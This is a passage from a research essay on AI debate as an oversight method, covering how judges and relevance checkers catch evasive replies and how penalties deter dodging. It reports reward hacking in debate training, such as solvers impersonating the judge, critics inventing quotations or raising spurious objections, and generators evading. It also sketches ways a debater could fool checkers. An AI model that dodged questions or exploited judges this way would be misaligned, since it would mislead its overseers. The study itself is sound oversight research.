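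Chinese was the only language with higher repetition scores than English under all three embedding models Lai tried, by about 0.05 each time. With the main embedding model, most of this gap disappeared when Lai translated the Chinese debates into English, so much of it may come from how that model represents Chinese. Instructing the debaters to add at least one new argument, example or other consideration in each turn lowered the score in every language. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which hadn't taken part in the debates, tended to rate the quality of debates lower when their repetition scores were higher.

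The score is much less reliable for individual replies. On 200 pairs of claims that people had labelled, it correlated with their judgements of repetition at only 0.195. One reason is that a rebuttal often restates the claim it attacks, so two claims can look nearly identical even though one argues against the other. Lai recommends the score for comparing large groups of debates and warns against using it as a standalone measure of quality.

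The score can favor an irrelevant reply over a relevant one. If Alice ignores Bob's question about the cube's weight and he asks it again, his turn looks repetitive, while her reply about Antarctica looks new. Telling debaters to say something new every turn could make this worse, since the easiest way to find new material is to move away from the question. A developer could still use the score to find stalled debates, then check whether someone is repeating a point because the other side hasn't answered it.

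### Diagnosing the discussion as a whole

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, measure how participants affect one another. Their models play city-planning stakeholders, political figures or members of a problem-solving team, and try to reach a shared position within five rounds. On the planning and political questions, each participant states a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in every round. A language model also scores the reasoning in each message from 0 to 1, taking the earlier discussion into account. Four measures follow from this:

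- **Engagement** is the average of reasoning score × size of the change in position.
- **Responsiveness** is how often participants move towards the others' previous average position, again weighted by reasoning.
- **Influence asymmetry** is how far one participant dominates the changes in everyone else's position.
- **Balance** is high when disagreement shrinks gradually, and low when it collapses in one round or keeps reversing.

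Suppose a participant moves from 2 to 1 with a reasoning score of 0.8, and the others' average was −1. The move adds 0.8 to the engagement total before averaging, and it counts as responsive because it's towards the others' average.

Pitre and colleagues tested the measures by deliberately spoiling debates. When they told participants to ignore each other, responsiveness fell by 79% and the other measures worsened by 7–21%. When people compared two debates, they preferred the more responsive one 67–73% of the time, while an ordinary language-model judge agreed with them 56–63% of the time.

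The four measures also correlated with correct answers on 100 MMLU-Pro questions, at 0.52–0.57 on average. When most participants started out wrong, high-scoring debates reached the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for low-scoring ones. However, some of that difference comes from how the measures are scored, because a group that starts out wrong usually has to change its mind to end up right, and changes of mind raise both the engagement and responsiveness scores.

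*The Value of Variance* (2026) uses three signals of a failing debate: how often a model changes its answer, how much the models disagree and how uncertain the final decision is. It reports that these signals reliably indicate failure, and that training based on them improved accuracy and reduced disagreement. This may be compatible with the results of Pitre and colleagues, who give little credit for changes with poor reasoning and found that accuracy levelled off or fell when some of their scores were very high. But a count of changed answers clearly isn't enough to show whether a discussion is going well.

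### What carries over to debates between opponents

Most of these formulas would not work in AI debate. Alice has to defend "the level falls" throughout. Because her position never changes, she would score zero for engagement and responsiveness even if she answered every question directly. Disagreement between the debaters isn't a warning sign either, because the rules require it.

FOCUS could still work if a developer applied it to the judge. On questions with known answers, the developer could record the probability the judge assigns to the right answer after every round and see where it drops. But the probability would also drop when Alice made a relevant false claim that the judge believed, so someone would have to read the turn to find out whether drift or a false claim had caused the drop.

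The remedies depend on cooperation. Unlike copies working together to find the right answer, a debater who is losing on the main question has a reason to ignore DRIFTPolicy's advice. If the only penalty for a dodge is rerunning the turn, Alice may as well dodge first and answer only when caught. DRIFTJudge also produces so many false alarms that rerunning every flagged turn would keep discarding Bob's good replies.

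Pitre and colleagues' method of spoiling debates on purpose should also work well for studying drift. A developer could secretly instruct one debater to lead the discussion away from the question over six turns while still answering the previous reply each time. The developer would know where the drift began and could measure how soon a checker flagged it. Checkers that read only the latest exchange would probably do badly.

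A checker for this kind of drift should test the current dispute against the main question. Recursion fixes the subject of each round, but the debaters can move a little further from the main question each time they choose a new subject. Before a new round, the developer could ask the judge how likely the water level is to fall if Alice wins the coming dispute, and how likely if Bob wins it. If both answers are 40%, the dispute isn't worth having. A judge who wrongly thought air pressure mattered would give two different answers, and the debate about glaciers would go ahead unless Bob used a turn to explain why it shouldn't.

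## Whether judges notice irrelevant replies

A relevance checker can only advise the judge, who picks the winner, so an irrelevant reply still works if the judge overlooks it. Few researchers have measured how often that happens. Most studies of debate record whether the judge chose the right answer, but a judge can miss an irrelevant reply and still choose correctly, or choose wrongly when every reply was relevant. The most direct evidence comes from political-debate experiments published seven years before Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate.

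### Listeners who forget the question

Rogers and Norton, in *The Artful Dodger* (2011), showed 333 people a four-minute video of a mock political debate. The second speaker always gave the same answer, about universal health care, but some viewers heard him asked about health care and others heard him asked about illegal drug use. Afterwards, the viewers tried to pick the question he had been asked from a list of four.

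When the answer matched the question, 85% of viewers correctly picked the question's topic. When it didn't, 45% picked the correct topic, drugs, and 40% picked health care, the topic of the answer. The 45% overstates how many viewers knew the topic, because some must have guessed. The remaining 15% picked one of the other two topics, so if guesses were spread evenly, about 7% of viewers picked drugs by luck.

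The viewers could have told what the answer was about, since 94% of a separate group who read it on paper said it fitted a question about health care. Rogers and Norton think that people watching a debate are busy deciding whether they like the speaker, and they tested this by giving viewers different instructions. Among those who saw the dodge, 25% remembered the question when told to attend to how they felt about the speakers, 39% with no particular instruction, and 69% when told to watch for whether the speakers answered. The difference between 25% and 39% could be chance, but the increase to 69% is too large to be.

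A second experiment used audio and added a question about the War on Terror, which is much further from health care. 54% of listeners remembered the question about drugs and 70% the one about terrorism. Listeners also rated the speaker from 1 to 6 on trust, likeability, honesty and capability. He averaged 3.46 when he answered the question, 3.28 when he dodged the question about drugs and 2.75 when he dodged the one about terrorism. Only the blatant dodge, of the terrorism question, clearly lowered his ratings. A debater who wants to avoid a question therefore does better to answer a closely related one, as Alice does when she talks about the density of ice.

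The third experiment suggests that judges may penalize honest debaters for halting delivery. The speaker answered the health care question in the same words, but with pauses and "um"s. Viewers rated him 2.78, compared with 3.24 when he fluently answered the wrong question. The classifier Eva-4B made a similar mistake when it marked down executives who answered directly but hedged.

In the last experiment, some viewers saw the text of the question on screen while the speaker talked. Among viewers who watched him dodge, 88% of those who saw the text later remembered the question, compared with 39% of those who didn't see it.

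This is an impressive result for such a simple change, but the experiment measured memory. Rogers and Norton count a dodge as detected if the listener recalls the question, and someone can recall a question without realising that the speaker failed to answer it. Viewers who could see the question throughout the answer would remember it better even if they never compared the answer with it. The same problem affects the 69% figure, because those viewers knew they would have to recall the questions. Rogers and Norton also don't report whether viewers in the on-screen experiment thought less of the speaker, so we don't know whether showing the question would have changed who won.

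Judges in AI debates usually read a transcript and can scroll back, so forgetting should matter less for them than for these viewers. But nobody announces the question. Bob's question may be one sentence in a hundred words, next to two objections and an argument of his own, and the judge has to work out which sentence Alice was supposed to answer.

### What misled the judges at New York University

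The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had more reason to pay attention. They competed on a leaderboard and could question the debaters. Each debate was about a science fiction story that the judge hadn't read. Two people who had read it argued for rival answers in turns of up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software verified. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of these debates and in 74% of consultancies with a human consultant.

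Michael and colleagues went through the wrong verdicts and tagged each one with everything that had gone wrong. Their percentages fit 24 debates and 25 consultancies, so each tag covers only a handful of cases. These are the tags that bear on relevance:

| What went wrong | Share of wrong debates | Share of wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | Doesn't apply | 52% |
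| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The honest debater didn't respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |

The 52% comes closest here to measuring successful evasion. In about 13 consultancies, the consultant kept the deciding passage out of the conversation and the judge failed to extract it. In some others, careful questioning brought the evidence out.

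These consultants quoted an average of 402 new characters per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters combined. Yet a round of consultancy gave the judge only 0.01 bits of information about the right answer, while a round of debate gave 0.09. (Moving a judge from 50% to 53% on the right answer is worth about 0.09 bits.) Part of the difference is because successful deception counts as negative information, and the averages include honest consultants. Still, every quotation was genuine, so judges can't gauge how much they are learning by counting true statements.

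The debate errors are harder to interpret, and the analysis gives no detection rate for irrelevant replies. The tag for failing to respond covers only honest debaters, and no tag covers a dishonest debater who dodged a question and got away with it. Some of the clear arguments that judges missed may have been complaints about a dodge, but the tags don't separate those from other arguments. Only wrong verdicts received tags, so we can't tell how many dodges the judges caught.

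Some judges stopped too early to see an irrelevant reply. The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, so a judge who stopped after one round had read two speeches and no replies. This happened in about six of the 24 debates that judges got wrong. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for at least one more round, but they didn't test this.

The judges would have lost little by continuing for another round. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge at 80% would make up the 0.05 penalty by reaching 83%. If Alice has just avoided the main question, asking her again seems worth that penalty.

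Judges also rated how well the debaters engaged with each other's arguments on a scale from 1 to 5, giving human debaters 2.5 and GPT-4 debaters 1.6. This suggests people notice when debaters don't answer each other's arguments, at least when it happens often. But nobody compared the ratings with a count of unanswered points, and GPT-4 had other faults that could have lowered its score. For instance, 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters.

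### How a fact-check can reward an irrelevant statement

In a small experiment that its author posted on an online forum in 2026, letting judges check a few facts made them worse at telling who was right.

The author used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-length descriptions of three imaginary continents, then produced 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated each question for three rounds, with each copy defending one answer. Each question was debated three times, for a total of 318 debates. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It hadn't seen the description, but it could ask an oracle whether the description supported particular statements. The oracle, another copy of the 70B model, had the description and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

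Each judge read the same transcripts with different numbers of checks. This is how often the dishonest debater won:

| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates) | 0.0% | Not tested |

With two checks, the dishonest side won about 30 debates under the 70B judge instead of 6, and about 83 under the 8B judge instead of 59. The smaller rise under the 8B judge with one check could be noise. Twenty checks seem to have reversed the increase, since the dishonest side won none of the 39 debates, but we might see the same result if its true win rate were as high as 7%.

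To find out why, the author read the debates that a judge got right without checks but wrong with them. In about 80% of the 8B judge's new errors, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. When the oracle confirmed it, the judge took this as a sign that the dishonest side had the better case.

The 70B judge made that mistake less often. In about 60% of its new errors, the oracle wrongly undermined the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said a government had paid a penalty of iron "without dispute". The text said the government had paid and didn't mention a dispute. The oracle answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed".

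One of the questions shows how easily a judge can make the kind of error the 8B judge made. It asks whether a blockade strengthened or weakened a federation called the Ossene Compact. The right answer is that it strengthened the Compact by forcing it to develop iron smelting. In a sample debate, the dishonest debater argues that the Compact had to abandon bronze and invest in iron. Suppose the judge asks the oracle whether the blockade forced the Compact to develop iron smelting. The oracle says yes, which seems to support the dishonest debater, but the honest debater had said the same thing. A "yes" was equally probable under both answers, so by the likelihood test the judge should have learned nothing about which answer was right.

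Without checks, the judge has to weigh the two cases as a whole. A check draws the judge's attention to one statement and labels it true, which makes the statement look like evidence even if it is irrelevant. A check would have the same effect on Alice's remark about the density of ice.

We shouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers. The study is small and unreviewed, and both Llama models were old by 2026. Only the author classified the errors, without reporting how many there were. The dishonest debaters also seem to have been weak, since a judge who knew nothing about the continents ruled against them 98% of the time. Like the NYU analysis, this one starts from errors, so we can't learn from it how often a judge saw an irrelevant statement and correctly ignored it.

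*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides a loose parallel with human participants, who checked an AI system's answers by researching them online. Afterwards, they were more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. The study's protocols were simpler than debate and it didn't measure relevance, so participants may have found true but irrelevant support or just looked for pages that agreed with the system.

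A judge with few checks could guard against this by writing down, before each one, how a "yes" or a "no" would change the verdict. If neither would change it, the check is a waste. A weak judge might get this wrong too, so it may be better to let the debaters choose the checks, with each allowed to nominate only the other's statements. Bob would never ask the oracle to check Alice's true remark about density, because a "yes" can only make her look good. He would nominate her claim about extra water. He could still pick a false but trivial statement, such as a wrong figure for the cube's exact weight. Nobody seems to have tried this rule.

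### Noticing tricks, and being outvoted

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked people directly whether they had noticed rhetorical tricks in a debate, but did not ask about irrelevance. They had language models argue over four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side's speeches contained a trick: padding, jargon, a logical fallacy, or anchoring the reader on early information. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the suspect they thought was guilty.

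The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that swayed at least one of six language-model judges, so a typical piece of padding or jargon might have a smaller effect.

Two of the tricks, fallacies and padding, come close to irrelevance. The fallacies included the straw man, in which a debater attacks a claim that the opponent didn't make. The padded speeches added a supporting reason as well as more words. The estimated shifts were 7.1 points for fallacies and 11.1 for padding, but neither alone is statistically distinguishable from zero.

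After giving a verdict, only 30% of participants correctly identified the side that had used a trick, and 11% identified the trick. Of those who identified the side, 48% had chosen it as the winner, compared with 63% of everyone else. Noticing may have protected them, but because the question came after the verdict, people who had already rejected a side may also have been readier to call it biased.

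Participants could also explain their verdicts, and 242 did. Those who focused on physical evidence chose the right suspect 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on things like motive or opportunity. This fits the idea that judges do better when they concentrate on what distinguishes the two answers. But there were only four stories, and the physical evidence in them may just have happened to point to the culprit. Liu and colleagues say the result doesn't show that directing people's attention to such evidence would help.

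The 2026 comparison of human and model judges by Carro and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy and confidence, but not whether they noticed irrelevant replies. People were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, while consultancy didn't help them. The results for models were mixed. When the researchers gave the models no prior belief about the topic, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall wasn't statistically significant.

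The study doesn't show whether Claude Sonnet 4 missed irrelevant replies that people caught, because nobody labelled those replies and a judge can go wrong for many other reasons. The data are public, so someone could label the irrelevant replies and test whether judges were wrong more often after debates that contained more of them.

One of their findings matters to designers who hope a panel will catch what a single judge misses. If only one of three judges sees that Alice never answered Bob, that judge has to hold out against the other two. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were alone in holding the right answer abandoned it during discussion 25.8% of the time. Judges who were alone in holding the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models did better, with lone judges abandoning the right answer 18.7% of the time and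 switching from the wrong answer to the right one 25.8% of the time.

Discussion didn't help human panels either. Their accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after they had discussed it. Pooling human judges' separate votes gave 62.5%, up from 43.1% before the debate. A vote can also overrule a lone judge who noticed that a question went unanswered. But if each judge records the unanswered questions before any discussion begins, the others can go back and check.

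### Aids for the judge

Rogers and Norton tested two possible aids, displaying the question and telling people to watch for dodges. Both helped people remember the question in a mock political debate, but neither seems to have had a comparable test in AI debate.

A debate has two questions worth displaying, the main one and the one Alice is supposed to be answering now. Rogers and Norton point out that television captions are often as vague as "the economy", which might make dodging easier. Alice's remark about density looks like an answer under the caption "displacement", but under "Does the floating cube push aside more than its own weight of water?" it's obvious that she hasn't said yes or no. The display should copy Bob's question from the transcript rather than let him reword it, since he could slip in an assumption that Alice has had no chance to dispute.

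Telling a model judge to look for dodges is the easiest way to help it, but extra instructions can have side effects. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines debates about whether computer programs are correct. The researchers sampled cases in which both debaters were right and the judge agreed with them after the opening statements, then switched to the wrong verdict after the full debate. In these cases, the judge tended to invent its own counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and trust them over both debaters. The researchers suspect that parts of the judge's instructions encouraged this, although they were meant to prevent it. With a larger judge, simplifying the instructions barely changed the scores.

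That study measured the accuracy of verdicts on code and didn't look at relevance. But a model told to find dodges might invent them too. It could easily flag Bob's argument from the cube's weight, because his first step doesn't mention the water level. Anyone who tests such an instruction should therefore report the false alarm rate along with the detection rate.

OpenAI's early judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had dealt with. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies free-form debate, which leaves this tracking to the judge. A list of unanswered objections beside the transcript would spare the judge this work, but someone has to decide when to cross an objection off.

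A language model would be a risky choice. The large models that graded the Touché debates passed more than half of the irrelevant replies, and a model with that weakness would cross off many objections that Alice had dodged. This could be worse than having no list, because the judge would stop looking for answers to them. It would be safer to let Bob cross off his own objections when he's satisfied. If Alice thinks she has answered one that he leaves open, she has to point to the sentence that answers it. The judge then sees something like this:

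- **Bob's question:** "Does the floating cube push aside more than its own weight of water?"
- **Alice's answer, according to her:** "Ice is less dense than water, which is why part of the cube sticks out."

Comparing two sentences is much easier than searching a transcript, and closer to the task on paper that 94% of Rogers and Norton's readers got right. Bob might leave everything open or fill the list with trivial objections, so the list should hold only a few at a time, and he would have to drop one to add another. Nobody appears to have tested a list like this with judges.

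Before naming a winner, the judge could give a separate verdict on whether each debater had answered the other's main question. The order matters because a judge who has already picked Alice will be inclined to find that she answered. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that judges assess the evidence, the logic and the responses to counterarguments before they decide. They cite research on courtroom judges that recommends checklists, but they haven't tested the idea on AI debates.

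The designer also has to decide how the relevance verdict affects the result. If it has no effect, the judge may notice Alice dodging a question and still let her win because her case sounded better overall. A stricter rule would treat an unanswered question as a concession, just as Irving and colleagues do with a debater's silence about a pixel. Bob could then lose a debate he deserved to win because of a mistaken verdict, for instance when he had rightly rejected a false presupposition. Giving the debater one more turn to answer before the concession counts would reduce that risk but lengthen the debate.

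Rogers and Norton's design would be a good way to test all four aids, because it changes only the question and keeps the reply the same. In one version of a debate, Bob asks why part of the cube sticks out of the water, and Alice answers that ice is less dense than water. In a second version, he asks whether the cube pushes aside more than its own weight, and she gives the same reply. Her words are as true and fluent in the second version as in the first, so a judge can spot the dodge only by comparing the reply with the question. The share of judges who say she didn't answer would be the detection rate in the second version and the false alarm rate in the first. If the judges also named a winner, the experiment would show whether noticing a dodge changes the result.

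## Rewarding relevance in training and how debaters may game it

A relevance checker gives debaters no reason to stop dodging the question unless a developer connects its labels to training. The checker could filter replies before the judge reads them, reduce a debater's reward, or advise the judge. It will make mistakes in any of these roles, and the kind of harm they cause depends on the role.

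### Filter, penalty or advice

A filter deletes flagged replies. If it misses a dodge, the judge reads the dodge as if there were no filter. A false alarm is worse, because the deleted reply might have decided the debate and the judge can't recover it. Claude Opus 4's false alarm rate in the Touché contest was about 10%. At that rate, an honest debater who makes three replies would lose at least one in 27% of debates. Asking for a new reply instead of deleting the flagged one lets Alice try again. If the checker catches 44% of her dodges, as Claude did, and its errors are independent, she has a 91% chance of getting one past it within three attempts.

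A penalty lowers a debater's reward for each flagged reply without changing the transcript. One false alarm does little harm because training averages over many debates. Consistent errors are more serious because debaters learn from them. For example, if the checker tends to flag hedged answers, debaters will learn to sound certain when they aren't.

If the checker's flag is only advice, the judge can overrule it, but this helps only if the judge looks at the reply before accepting the flag. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a similar condition for critics who comment on another model's answer. A critic improved the judge's verdicts only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its comments as claims to verify. In the two model pairings where the critic didn't help, judges verified answers much less often with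 a critic than without one.

Advice should therefore tell the judge what to look for, as in "Alice hasn't said whether the cube pushes aside more than its own weight." The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues slightly supports this. Among people who read a debate containing a rhetorical trick, those who alluded to bias in their explanations sided with the debater who used the trick 8 times out of 13, about as often as people who noticed nothing. Those who pointed to a flaw in the reasoning sided with that debater 9 times out of 19. Those who based their verdict on inconsistencies did so only 2 times out of 8, compared with 119 out of 188 for everyone else. These groups are tiny, and nobody told the readers what to look for, so advice might not have the same effect.

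### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose evading a question raises Alice's expected reward by g, because a direct answer would expose a flaw in her case. The checker has a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f, and each flag costs the debater L. If V is what Alice expects from answering directly, before any penalty, then she can expect:

- V − fL if she answers
- V + g − dL if she evades

Evading doesn't pay if the second amount is smaller than the first, which is true when

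L(d − f) > g

How well a checker deters dodging depends on the difference between the share of dodges it flags and the share of direct answers it flags. A checker that flags 60% of dodges and 50% of direct answers deters no better than one that flags 10% of dodges and no direct answers.

We can apply this to two of the Touché graders, using the rates worked out earlier from their published scores:

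| Grader | d | f | L must exceed | Honest debater's loss per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.18 | 0.01 | about 6g | about 0.06g |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.44 | 0.10 | about 3g | about 0.3g |

These are rough figures. Given the rounding in the published scores, the first threshold could be anywhere from about 4.5g to 9g.

Suppose the reward is the judge's probability that a debater is right, and a dodge typically adds 0.1 to it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker, the penalty for a flagged reply would have to be about 0.6 to deter dodging, which is more than a debater gains by moving the judge from 50% to certainty. Honest debaters would still lose less with Gemini than with Claude, because Gemini flags irrelevant replies about 18 times as often as relevant ones, while Claude flags them only about four times as often. If both debaters answer directly and the checker treats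 them alike, their expected losses cancel in a zero-sum game, but the false alarms still add noise to training.

However, the checker may be more likely to flag a proper refusal, such as Bob's denial that the bubble took up any extra space in the water, than other honest replies. Suppose it flags 40% of proper refusals and 10% of direct answers, and the penalty is 3g. Refusing then adds 0.9g to Bob's expected penalty. Unless refusing improves his chances with the judge by more than that, training will teach him to accept Alice's false presupposition. A developer who raises the penalty to deter evasion also raises the expected penalty for honest refusals.

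### Why the rates would change

The detection rate in the formula is an average over the dodges in a fixed set of transcripts, but Alice can choose which kind of dodge to use. Suppose half the dodges in the set change the subject and half restate the question without answering it. If the checker catches 80% of the first kind and 8% of the second, its average is 44%. A debater trained against it would restate questions instead of changing the subject. If the checker also flags 10% of direct answers, d − f for that debater is 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02, so no penalty can deter her, and a larger one would make evasion more attractive.

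Training would affect the other quantities too. Bob will learn to phrase his answers in ways the checker accepts, which is good if it means he starts with a plain yes or no. The gain from evading will shrink if Bob gets better at pointing out dodges to the judge, and grow if Alice's dodges become harder to notice. A penalty that was large enough at the start of training may therefore be too small by the end.

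### What debate training has rewarded so far

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama 3 8B to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. They fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts to act as the judge. A speech's reward was how confident the judge would be in the speaker's side at the end of the debate. Training compared pairs of speeches for the same side and moved the model towards the one with the higher reward.

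The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, while training a lone consultant to be persuasive brought no such improvement. But a dodge earned the same reward as an answer if it left the judge equally confident.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), is the main study of debate training so far. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgements supply the reward. In their debates, a solver answers a competition-style maths problem, a critic attacks the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the final answer is correct. The same Gemini model learns to be both solver and critic. The judge votes eight times, the solver's reward is the share of votes it wins, and the critic gets the rest. Kenton and colleagues also penalised badly formatted output and critiques over a word limit.

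A solver trained without a critic learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. Rewarding the solver from an answer key gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with an answer key.

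In early experiments without a word limit, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, though Kenton and colleagues say it also stops the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The word limit is encouraging for penalties in general, but it is unusually easy to enforce because a program can count words without error. In the formula above, this means d is 1 and f is 0, so a penalty just larger than g is enough.

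Their critic's default instructions came close to a relevance rule, telling it to confirm correct solutions, ignore minor issues and raise only a "single, outcome-changing error". The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, having learned to quibble about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. Instructions that asked instead for the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour. The instruction to stay relevant had little lasting effect because the reward favoured objecting.

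In one debate, the solver correctly answered a problem about logarithms. The critic objected to how the solver had ruled out x = 1, a special case that isn't a solution anyway, and called this "the single, outcome-changing error". A checker that looked for claims of relevance would have rated the objection highly. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected it. Such quibbles rarely won a majority of the eight votes, but even one vote earned the critic an eighth of a point. Giving the whole reward to whoever won the majority would have removed that incentive, but it would also have made the training signal cruder.

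A relevance penalty wouldn't have stopped all of the critic's tricks. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations or claimed that the solver had misread the problem. These accusations were false but relevant, since a solver who has misread the problem will probably get the wrong answer. A relevance checker that leaves the judge to decide what is true should therefore pass them.

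Exploiting the judge also seems to generalise well. Rewards from the language-model judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's exploitable errors may vary less from question to question than the maths does. If the same is true of relevance checkers, a trick that works in a debate about ice cubes may also work in one about prime numbers, and Alice would learn it quickly.

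They also tried training without a critic, with the judge choosing the better of two solutions. The solver learned to exploit this setup even faster. This is a reason to be cautious about pairwise relevance scores, which would also reward whichever of two replies looked better.

Other groups have reported similar problems. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent study on easier maths problems in which accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate with rewards designed to match the theory, but still describe the outcome as incentive misalignment. Carro and colleagues call preventing the exploitation of judges an open challenge.

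*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested debate as a source of reward labels without training the debaters. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy. The critic helped mainly by making the judge endorse wrong answers less often, a drop of 7 to 10 points. Endorsing a wrong answer is the more harmful error in training because it rewards the model for being wrong.

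Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening comments. Later rebuttals made no measurable difference, which suggests that their relevance hardly mattered either. But these debaters hadn't trained against the judge, and the relevance of replies may matter more in training. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs with the weakened judge, letting the solver reply to the critic kept the judge reliable for longer and improved the solver's accuracy.

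None of these three studies rewarded relevance. Two based the reward on the judge's verdict or confidence, and Kenton and colleagues added penalties for length and formatting. The third study only tested labels. We therefore don't know whether a relevance reward would improve debate training or only give debaters another model to fool.

### A penalty for evasive answers

The closest precedent comes from work on hallucinations, which are statements that a model's source document contradicts or doesn't support. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a generator to write hallucinated answers and a detector to catch them. The detector checks each answer ten times, and the generator's reward is the share of checks that miss the hallucination. An answer caught in three of the ten checks earns 0.7, but one that is never caught earns nothing, because the goal is to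 produce hallucinations that are hard but possible to detect.

With this reward alone, the generator could cheat by answering faithfully, since the detector would rarely flag a faithful answer. So Yang and colleagues rewarded it only for answers that omitted the correct answer or mentioned a name that wasn't in the question or the document. The generator then learned to refuse or to write something trivial. These evasive answers qualified for the reward because they omitted the correct answer, and they contained nothing false for the detector to find.

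Yang and colleagues responded by setting the reward to −1 for refusals and for trivial or evasive answers. They find refusals by searching for keywords, and ask the base model to identify the trivial or evasive answers. They say their tests confirm that these safeguards suppress this kind of cheating.

The effect of a −1 reward depends on how well the check works. Suppose an evasive answer earns 0.9 and a genuine attempt earns 0.5 when neither is flagged. If the check had Gemini 2.5 Flash's detection and false alarm rates from Touché, the expected reward would be 0.82 × 0.9 − 0.18, or about 0.56, for evading and about 0.49 for a genuine attempt, so the generator would keep evading. With Claude Opus 4's rates, the expected reward would be only 0.06 for evading and 0.35 for a genuine attempt.

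Debate is a harder case because debaters sometimes have a good reason to refuse a question. Yang and colleagues' generator never has such a reason, since its only task is to write a hallucination.

### Restating the question

One likely way to game a relevance checker is to repeat the question in place of an answer. When Bob asks whether the floating cube pushes aside more than its own weight of water, Alice might say:

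"Whether the floating cube pushes aside more than its own weight of water is exactly the right question. To answer it directly, we have to consider the weight of the ice, the space the bubble takes up and the water around them."

This reply uses all of Bob's key words and promises a direct answer, but doesn't say yes or no. Language models that classified political interviews often labeled replies as answers when they only stayed on topic, so some checkers would probably pass this one.

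Alice could also add, "I have now fully answered Bob's question." The solver that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic used comments like "The judge is convinced" and earned high rewards with wrong answers. The checker should ignore anything a debater says about the quality of her own reply.

A better test is to ask the checker which answer Alice gave. It would be given Bob's question and her reply, and would have to choose "yes", "no" or "can't tell" and quote the words that support its choice. It would not be told which side she is defending, because with that information it could fill in the answer she ought to have given. For questions such as "how much", it would have to extract a number.

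Alice can adapt to this test too, by answering "yes, in one sense" and never explaining which sense. But that at least gives Bob a "yes" to quote and attack. The test also needs to let debaters reject the question if they quote the assumption they dispute. Otherwise, it would flag Bob's proper refusals.

### Calling a good point irrelevant

A debater can also use the relevance rules to attack. Instead of answering Bob's question, Alice says, "The weight of the water is a distraction. The puzzle asks about its level." If the judge agrees, Alice no longer has to answer the question that would defeat her argument.

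Kenton and colleagues anticipated this tactic in one experiment, where they told the critic to mislead the judge and suggested ways to defend a wrong solution, including to "dismiss real errors as irrelevant". A sample debate between two copies of Arnesen and colleagues' trained model contains a milder version. The debaters disagree about why a family in a story is travelling. Each quotes a character and says that the other has misinterpreted the quotation and that it's about something else. One transcript can't show how often this happens, but a judge who hasn't read the story would struggle to tell which complaint was justified.

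Penalties make false accusations more tempting. Suppose the checker examines a reply only when the opponent complains, and wrongly flags 10% of relevant replies. If a flag lowers Bob's score by 3g and the game is zero-sum, Alice gains 0.3g on average each time she complains about a relevant reply. To make such complaints lower her score on average, the developer would have to deduct more than a third of g whenever the checker rejects one.

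A more elegant remedy would be to make a debater who calls a point irrelevant concede it. Alice loses nothing by conceding that the cube pushes aside exactly its own weight of water if she really thinks this makes no difference. But conceding it would defeat her answer, so she won't want to call the point irrelevant. When Alice insists on arguing about whether the cube weighs 91 or 92 grams, Bob can accept either figure and move on.

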